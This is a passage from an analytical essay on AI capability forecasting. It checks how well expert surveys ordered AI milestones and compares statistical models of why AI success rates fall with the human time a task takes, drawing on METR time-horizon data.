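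Pairing each milestone AI had reached with each one it had not gives 220 pairs. Based on the median answers of respondents who gave years, the experts expected the reached milestone first in 105 pairs and the unreached one first in 57. The other 58 pairs were tied, mostly because 15 milestones have a median of exactly ten years. Excluding ties, the experts put 65% of the pairs in the right order, a measure called concordance. If the forecast order were unrelated to the outcomes, concordance would be at least this high about one time in seven.

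### The order by late 2026

The table below shows progress on 13 of the milestones up to late 2026, chosen to cover several domains. The forecasts are the median dates from Grace and colleagues' 2016 survey.

| Milestone | Forecast | Achieved | Source for the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best players at new Angry Birds levels | 2019 | Not shown | Levermore |
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | 2019 | Levermore; *Forecasting AI Progress* |
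| Fold laundry like a shop employee | 2022 | Not yet | Levermore; Playground |
| Beat the best StarCraft 2 players | 2022 | Not shown | Levermore |
| Learn to sort very large lists | 2022 | By February 2023 | Levermore |
| Answer simple factual questions better than an expert | 2023 | By February 2023 | Levermore |
| Transcribe noisy speech like a typical person | 2024 | By February 2023 | Levermore |
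| Write Python code for simple algorithms | 2024 | By February 2023 | Levermore |
| Assemble any LEGO set | 2024 | Not yet | Levermore; Playground |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 2025 | 2020 (disputed) | *Forecasting AI Progress* |
| Write a high-scoring school history essay | 2026 | 2023 | Levermore |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2050 | By 2026 | InternetUA |
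| Routinely prove theorems fit for top journals | 2059 | 2026 (disputed) | Leech and colleagues |

Several of these entries require judgment. "Not shown" means Levermore judged the milestone unmet in 2023 and its status since then is unclear. The evidence on laundry and LEGO is indirect, as it comes from Playground's November 2026 finding that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved. *Forecasting AI Progress* cites a 2020 paper on Agent57, a system that beat the standard human benchmark on Atari games, but Levermore did not count the Atari milestone as met. One history teacher gave a ChatGPT essay a mark of 5 out of 9, which is a pass but not a high mark. Levermore thought GPT-4, released in March 2023, was probably good enough to meet the essay milestone. The Putnam entry is an inference from AI's perfect scores at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad. The theorem milestone requires AI to come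 up with the theorems as well as prove them, whereas OpenAI's October 2026 results answered questions that people had posed.

The rank correlation between the forecast order and the actual order is −0.11. The milestones AI reached by February 2023 are tied for first, because Levermore doesn't date them individually. The two mathematics milestones are tied with each other, and the four milestones that AI hasn't reached, or hasn't been shown to reach, are tied for last. Of the 56 pairs without a tie, 27 (48%) are in the forecast order.

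| Treatment of disputed cases | Rank correlation | Pairs in the expected order |
|---|---|---|
| As in the table of milestones | −0.11 | 48% |
| All Atari games not achieved | −0.01 | 51% |
| Theorems not achieved | −0.01 | 53% |
| StarCraft achieved before 2023 | 0.08 | 57% |
| Angry Birds and StarCraft left out | 0.34 | 68% |

The result depends most on the two games. Leaving them out is reasonable if AI companies have lost interest in them, since a lab may be able to reach a milestone but never try. But even a correlation of 0.34 would arise by chance about one time in seven with so few milestones. Choosing a different 13 could also change the result.

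The forecasts looked better in early 2023, when 60% of the pairs whose order was known among these 13 milestones were in the expected order. The order of 14 more pairs has since become clear, and 12 of them went against the forecast because AI reached the essay and mathematics milestones before the physical tasks and the two games.

### Early mathematics, late housework

Forecasts that are all 20 years too late can still put milestones in the right order. The 2016 survey predicted most of the language and programming milestones only a few years too late, which barely affects their order. Its errors on mathematics were much larger. AI matched the best Putnam entrants about 24 years earlier than forecast and, if the October 2026 results count, reached research mathematics 33 years earlier.

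Among the 13 milestones, Angry Birds and laundry are the largest errors in the other direction, where AI took longer than forecast. The survey expected AI to fold laundry by 2022, and it is now more than four years late. The survey also expected AI to fold laundry about 38 years before it could do research mathematics, but AI did the mathematics first. This is the largest reversal of the forecast order involving a physical task. The reversal between Angry Birds and research mathematics may be even larger, at 40 years.

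AI reached mathematics milestones early and physical ones late, as Moravec's paradox would suggest, but the paradox doesn't explain every result. Levermore found that by 2023, AI had progressed faster than expected in writing text and code, but slower than expected in robotics and in games, which don't require a body. AI met the poker milestone on time.

The experts may have relied too much on human difficulty. They put folding laundry, which almost anyone can do, near the beginning of the list, and the Putnam contest, which the survey question described as hard for the best young mathematicians, near the end. This explanation is only a guess, since the survey didn't collect their reasons, but it would account for why their largest errors are on tasks where human difficulty is especially misleading.

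### How the later surveys changed the order

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast dates moved earlier for 21 of the 32 milestones and later for 11. The average shift was one year earlier, with a standard deviation of two years. Shifts of this size can reorder the many milestones with similar dates, but they don't move mathematics ahead of physical work.

Forecasts changed more between 2016 and 2023. In 2016, researchers expected AI to work out the physical laws of a virtual world in about 15 years, but to need more than 30 to win the Putnam and more than 30 to write a bestselling novel. In 2023, they expected the physical laws to take 12 years and each of the other two to take less than ten. Progress in language models had evidently changed the order in which they expected some milestones, as well as how soon they expected them.

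But the 2023 respondents still expected AI to do physical work before the hardest mathematics. They thought AI would be able to install the electrical wiring in a new house in 17 years, prove theorems for top journals in 22, and solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in 27, or around 2050. One of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis, was solved in November 2026, but with human input that the survey ruled out. Even so, AI is much closer to solving such a problem alone than to wiring a house, since robots still struggle to load a dishwasher.

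Respondents don't always seem to have known what AI could already do. A commenter on the forum version of Levermore's post pointed out that the 2022 experts predicted AI would take about five years to reach several milestones that ChatGPT reached within months, and at least one that AI had clearly reached before the survey came out. Such mistakes also affect the predicted order of milestones, because they place tasks AI could already do after tasks it couldn't.

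The wording of a question can matter more than any of these changes. In 2023, researchers gave an even chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but gave the same chance for every *occupation* only by 2116. These should be nearly the same event, so it is unsafe to compare the forecast for a task in one part of the survey with the forecast for an occupation in another. AI Impacts gives the example of "math research" and "AI researcher". Their dates seem to show that AI research is harder, but the difference may come from asking about a job instead of a task.

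### Bets on the Olympiad

In early 2022, the AI researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky used how hard the problems are for people to forecast whether an AI system would win a gold medal at one of the Mathematical Olympiads from 2022 to 2025. Christiano published odds of 8%, and Yudkowsky at least 16%.

Christiano mainly believed that the hardest Olympiad problems would be very hard for machines. Among people, solving those problems is closely correlated with winning gold, so gold seemed unlikely too. But he concluded from past exams that the correlation is much weaker for machines, because many geometry problems and inequalities that challenge people can be solved by mechanical calculation, and solving four of the six problems was enough for gold in some years. He therefore raised his estimate for gold considerably. He gave only a 4% chance to an AI system solving the hardest problem,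 as identified each year by a rule based on position and subject.

Christiano correctly expected AI to reach gold before solving the hardest problem, but he was far too pessimistic about gold. One reader had expected the opposite order, because a problem that is hard for people may have a one-line proof that a machine can find. In 2024, Google's AlphaProof solved the sixth problem, but under the forecast's rule the hardest was the third, a combinatorics problem that AlphaProof failed to solve. In 2025, two experimental models reached the gold medal score without solving the hardest problem.

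In forecasts published just before the 2025 contest, Epoch AI gave a 60% chance that a language model would solve at least three problems, but only a 5% chance that one would solve problem 3 or 6 or find a clearly creative solution. Both experimental models solved problem 3, which Chen rated only medium that year. The result surprised Epoch partly because it had judged the problems' difficulty by their position, before anyone had seen the exam.

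### Recent panels and superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of experts, superforecasters (people with an exceptional forecasting record) and members of the public about AI. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Institute asked when AI would have an 80% chance of success on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median answer was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among members of the public.

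The same panel expected AI to reach a broader milestone much later, which was outperforming strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens at some point this century, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The two groups differ by two or three years on each date, but both expect about two decades to pass between day-long software tasks and this broader milestone.

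This order is plausible because AI does much worse on messy work and computer use than on tidy software tasks. But it is also easy to get right, since the broad milestone includes software professionals, so the answers are weak evidence of which occupations the panel expects AI to master first.

The panel may also have been wrong to expect a software milestone before a mathematics one. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. That suggests a date in the 2030s, probably after the eight-hour software milestone, but AI had already solved or substantially helped to solve one by the end of 2026. The software milestone may be hard to confirm even after AI reaches it, because it corresponds to a 50% time horizon of about 40 hours, which is longer than any of METR's tasks.

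The panel has also been too cautious about programming contests. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the Institute reports that the median expert expected AI to solve 14% of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of these problems soon after the survey closed. The forecast was off by about five years, but this error doesn't affect the order of easy and hard problems. By contrast, the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the forecasters it tracked in 2025 were about right on benchmarks, although they underestimated AI companies' revenue.

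### Would human time have done better?

Nobody timed people on the 2016 milestones, and for many of them human time makes little sense as a measure of difficulty. A StarCraft game may last 15 minutes, but the milestone is to beat the best players, which takes people years of practice. Human time therefore can't be fairly tested against the experts' forecasts across the full list.

For milestones that involve a single piece of written work, human time can be roughly compared with the expert forecasts. A simple factual question takes a person a minute or two, a short Python program perhaps 15 minutes, a history essay a few hours, the Putnam exam six hours, and a publishable theorem months. Ranking these five by human time gives the same order as the experts' forecasts. That order is also consistent with the order in which AI reached them, so these milestones can't show which method predicts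 better.

Folding a shirt takes a person well under a minute, so ranking the milestones by human time would put laundry first. The experts also put it first, but AI either did it after all five written tasks or still hasn't done it. With laundry included, both methods order 8 of 13 untied pairs correctly (62%). On these six milestones, the experts' knowledge of AI made their forecasts no more accurate than human time, even though robotics is where human time most needed correcting.

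## Why success falls with human time, and why it sometimes does not

AI systems don't work at human speed, but they still tend to fail more often on tasks that take people longer. The simplest explanation is that longer tasks have more steps, and each step is another chance to fail.

### Every step has to succeed

Suppose a task has n steps, an AI system completes each one with probability p regardless of what came before, and a single failure ruins the task. Its chance of completing the task is then p^n.

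| Steps | Each step succeeds 99% of the time | Each step succeeds 99.5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 95% |
| 69 | 50% | 71% |
| 200 | 13% | 37% |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) shows that if a system gets each step right with probability p, it can complete a task of ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps half the time. That is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 138 at 99.5%, so halving the error rate doubles the length of task the system can do. If error rates fall by a constant proportion each year, this task length grows exponentially. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) uses this to explain METR's trend.

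Nobody knows how many steps METR's tasks have. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, therefore replaced steps with minutes of human time and assumed that an AI system runs the same risk of failure in each minute:

chance of success = 0.5^(human time / half-life)

The half-life is the 50% time horizon. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so a system with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The formula predicts that the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. METR estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizons at 15 minutes for 80% and 59 minutes for 50%, a ratio of about a quarter, which is close to the predicted third given the noise. Ord's curve fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, with one parameter fewer. Holmes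 and Schmitt later used the same kind of curve for Project Euler.

If this were the whole explanation, human time would rank tasks exactly by their difficulty for AI. AI would do better on a longer task than on a shorter one only because of luck or errors in the recorded times.

### When mistakes can be repaired

Repairing mistakes doesn't necessarily change the shape of the curve. A system that fixes half its errors as it goes behaves like one with half the error rate, so its half-life doubles but its risk is still constant throughout the task. The formula no longer holds when the chance of recovery depends on how much of the work is done. Suppose a system makes an error in 1% of steps, but tests at the end let it fix up to three errors. It then completes 86% of 200-step tasks and 43% of 400-step tasks, whereas the formula would give 74% (86% squared) for the longer tasks. Its risk rises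 with length because long tasks use up its three repairs. The risk could instead fall for a system that gets to know a codebase while working on it.

Ord noticed that people's success falls more slowly with task length than a constant risk of failure implies. METR's baseliners succeeded on about half of tasks that took an hour and a half. At a constant risk, they would succeed on 0.4% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%. (Ord's essay gives 6.25% for 12 hours, which is the figure for six.) People may be better than AI at recovering from mistakes, though Ord points out that mixing strong and weak people would produce the same pattern.

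Sinha and colleagues tested within-task risk directly by varying the length of a single task. They gave models a list of words with a number for each. In every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models had near-perfect accuracy on the first step. Yet without written reasoning, even the best model tested fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns.

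Accuracy on each new step also fell as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers replaced the record of a model's earlier answers with one containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors the record contained, the more the model made. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reason before answering did not. GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps in one turn, and Claude 4 Sonnet could carry out 432. So the risk of failure can rise within a task, at least for some models on this very artificial task.

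### Does the risk fall as a task goes on?

Other researchers reached the opposite conclusion from METR's data. Hamilton (2026) fitted a Weibull curve, which engineers and doctors use to study when machines fail or patients die:

chance of success = e^(−(human time / s)^k)

Here s sets the time scale and k sets how the risk changes as the task goes on. The risk is constant if k is 1, which gives Ord's curve, falls if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton found k below 1 for every AI system, and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones. For people, k was about 0.37.

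| Human time of the task | k = 1 | k = 0.6 | k = 0.37 | METR's curve, slope 0.6 per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% | 88% |
| Equal to the horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Ten times the horizon | 0.1% | 6% | 20% | 12% |

This persuaded Ord to abandon the assumption of constant risk in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Ord was convinced because k was significantly below 1 for every system. A better fit alone would prove little, because the constant-risk curve is a special case of the Weibull curve, so the Weibull curve always fits at least as well.

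However, the Weibull curve doesn't fit better than METR's. Hamilton found that each curve was the better fit for seven models. The two curves differ most for very short and very long tasks, where there is the least data. According to Ord, the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as METR's curve does.

### Easy and hard tasks mixed together

The failure rate can fall across tasks even if the risk doesn't fall within any of them. Suppose half of all tasks are easy and half are hard, and an AI system has a half-life of four hours on the easy ones and 15 minutes on the hard ones. The risk is constant within each kind.

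| Human time of the task | Easy kind | Hard kind | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 96% | 50% | 73% |
| 1 hour | 84% | 6% | 45% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 0% | 25% |

If every task had the same constant risk of failure per minute of human time, a 73% success rate at 15 minutes would imply 28% at one hour and less than 1% at four hours. The mixture has a much higher success rate on long tasks because nearly all the successes there come from the easy kind of task. Someone who saw only the last column would conclude that the system becomes more reliable as it works.

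Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that a mixture of constant risks can produce any curve of METR's form with a slope of up to 0.69 per doubling of human time, and METR's average slope is about 0.6. A mixture of rising risks can produce the same curve, so METR could not tell the two apart from success rates across tasks, however many tasks it added. Hamilton's k is therefore only a lower limit on the k within tasks. In one of Zhao's simulations, every task had a constant risk, so the true k was 1, but the Weibull fit gave 0.53.

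### What repeated runs add

Running a system twice on the same task helps show whether its risk of failure stays constant, falls or rises as it works. If the risk is constant, the system should succeed on both runs of a one-hour task as often as it succeeds on one run of a two-hour task of the same kind. If the risk falls, two runs repeat the riskier early period, so the single task with the same success rate is longer than two hours. If the risk rises, that task is shorter than two hours.

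Zhao applied this test to METR's published runs and found no significant evidence of a falling risk in any of the main analyses. For the median of the five strongest systems on METR's original suite, two successes on a one-hour task were about as common as one success on a 79-minute task. This points to a rising risk, and the result was statistically significant for all five systems even when Zhao compared only runs that METR had started at different times. The evidence from Time Horizon 1.1 is weaker. In the same comparison, the result was significant for three of the five strong systems with suitable data. When Zhao used all pairs of runs but only tasks with baseliners' times, it was significant for none of the ten systems.

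The test assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. It also assumes that success follows METR's smooth curve, even though Nguyen and Fithian found a flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes. Most importantly, reading the result as a rising risk assumes that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task that continues for another hour. Nobody can check this, because METR's data never include the same task at two lengths.

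It seems at least as plausible that a system can do some tasks and not others, with human time as a loose guide to which. If a system always solved some tasks and never solved others, two successes would be exactly as common as one, and Zhao's test would give the strongest possible sign of a rising risk, even though nothing would be accumulating during the task. Nguyen and Fithian found that repeated runs of one system on one task usually do end the same way, so luck at each step cannot be the main reason systems fail METR's tasks.

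### Missing skills

A long task may fail because it is more likely to contain something the system cannot do at all. The forum post *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* turns this idea into a formula. It treats a task as a number of random draws proportional to its length, each giving the difficulty of one part, and assumes that the hardest part decides whether the system succeeds. The system's ability is the highest of its own set of draws. Since the highest number overall is equally likely to be any of the draws,

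chance of success = horizon / (horizon + human time)

On METR's success curve with a slope of 0.69 per doubling of human time, a system with a one-hour horizon would succeed on a third of two-hour tasks and one in eleven ten-hour tasks. The slopes for the 14 AI systems in the post range from 0.49 to 0.78 and average 0.6. Errors in the human times would explain why most are a little flatter than 0.69.

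This account predicts inversions, because a short task can contain a very hard part, and it also predicts how often they occur. If one task is twice as long as another, it has two thirds of their combined draws, so it contains the hardest part of either task 67% of the time. The last column repeats the rough estimate for GPT-5 from METR's data.

| Human time of the longer task | Harder for AI if the hardest part decides | Estimate for GPT-5 |
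|---|---|---|
| Twice the shorter task's | 67% | 60% |
| Four times | 80% | 70% |
| Ten times | 91% | 81% |
| A hundred times | 99% | 96% |

The formula's predictions are fairly accurate given that nothing in it was fitted to these pairs, although real inversions seem more common than it predicts. A missing skill would also explain why repeated runs agree, and why the same tasks tend to be unexpectedly hard for different AI systems. But the formula ignores failures on easier parts. Ord replied that a more natural formula would require the system to pass every part in turn, with a different chance of success on each. Constant risk and a single decisive part would then be the two extremes.

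### Harder in kind

Long tasks may also require abilities that short ones don't, such as planning or keeping track of a changing goal. Length would then predict failure only because longer tasks are usually harder. Hamilton notes that METR's data cannot separate length from difficulty.

On this account, AI should do well on tasks that take people long only because they are repetitive, and badly on short tasks that require the same abilities as long ones. Kwa and colleagues' folder task fits this pattern, since meaningless file names doubled the time people took while o1's success rate rose. The flat slope that Mertens and colleagues found for office tasks also fits, if a 700-word answer leaves out most of what makes a week-long project difficult. But length alone can evidently still cause failures, since no system completed METR's repetitive task of adding simple comments to ten files.

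### Work that a program can check

A different explanation starts from how developers train AI systems. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* proposes that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how easily the result can be verified. The best tasks for training have answers that everyone agrees on, and checks that take seconds, cover many answers at once, have little noise, and score better answers above worse ones. Karpathy takes a similar view in *Verifiability*. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), he calls verifiability the most predictive feature, because it determines how much an AI system can practise.

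How easily a task can be checked does not depend directly on how long it takes a human. A team may need years to build a large social media site, but any user can quickly see whether it works. Anyone can invent a diet in a minute, but testing its benefits takes years. Based on checkability, AI should therefore master long tasks that a program can grade before much shorter tasks of other kinds that need human judgment. This fits the contrast METR found between easily verified software projects and tasks that need strategic judgment.

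Checkability doesn't explain why success falls with length on METR's tasks, since a program scores nearly all of them. It also can't easily explain why horizons have been far shorter on computer use than on software, since computer-use benchmarks have automatic checks too. Practice on real websites is slow, which may be part of the reason, and Wei counts speed as part of checkability. But checkability has five properties and no agreed way to combine them, so almost any result can be made to fit afterwards.

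Wei's main evidence is that AI has solved most benchmarks, and most benchmarks are easy to check. Wei also says that benchmarks that aren't easy to check struggle to become popular. If so, most solved benchmarks would be easy to check even if checkability made no difference to AI success. Nobody seems to have run a fair test, which would have people rate the checkability of a varied set of tasks in advance, then compare those ratings with human time as predictors of AI success.

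| Account | Inversions it predicts |
|---|---|
| Constant risk per minute | None, apart from luck and timing errors |
| Missing skills | Scattered among tasks of similar length, rare when lengths differ greatly |
| Harder in kind | Long repetitive tasks before short demanding ones |
| Checkability | Long checkable tasks before short ones that need judgment |

### BRIDGE: predicting human time from AI results

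If the link between human time and AI difficulty is strong enough, AI successes and failures should also predict how long tasks take people. Liu and colleagues made such predictions with a method called BRIDGE. It first applies item response theory to results from METR's original suite and four other benchmarks to place every task on one scale of AI difficulty. It then fits a straight line between AI difficulty and the logarithm of human time on METR's tasks. The line has an R² of 0.81, and each extra unit of difficulty corresponds to 2.26 times as much human time. BRIDGE uses this line to estimate human time for tasks from the other benchmarks.

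On Cybench, 92.3% of BRIDGE's predictions were within a factor of two of the first-solve time. The R² was 0.45, which corresponds to about 73% of pairs in the right order. On SWE-bench Verified, predicted times rose with each step up in the annotators' time categories. BRIDGE's predictions were better on both benchmarks than guesses from Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. The two models put the Cybench tasks in roughly the right order but guessed too high. This may be partly because the researchers asked them how long an expert would take, then compared the answers with the fastest team's time.

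BRIDGE's accuracy on Cybench is a little puzzling for the same reason. Peters found that horizons on hacking tasks were about a tenth of METR's for software. If contest problems are that much harder for AI than software tasks with the same recorded time, BRIDGE should have predicted times about ten times too long. BRIDGE may have avoided this error because little data connects the two benchmarks. GPT-4o is the only model with results on both, and the rest of the comparison relies on models that shared a third benchmark.

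The method seems to fail on GDPval. BRIDGE's most common predictions for these office tasks are 4 to 15 minutes, but the median time that professionals reported was five hours, at least 20 times as long. Liu and colleagues don't compare the two. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, because Gemini 3 Pro judged the work without seeing an expert's version, and work that was only "close to meeting the requirements" counted as success. But the gap would also appear if office work is easier for AI than its length suggests. BRIDGE predicts the length of a METR task that is equally hard for AI, which equals human time only if office tasks and METR tasks of the same length are equally hard for AI.

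Accurate predictions on many kinds of work would show that such a common rate exists, but not why, since either missing skills or accumulating mistakes could produce it. BRIDGE also estimates that horizons double about every six months, close to METR's original seven. Because BRIDGE draws on more benchmarks, its estimate is further evidence that AI ability is growing, but its times in minutes still come from METR's tasks and are especially doubtful within the flat stretch.

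Liu and colleagues left out the Cybench tasks that no model had solved, so their accuracy figures do not cover tasks that AI could not yet do.
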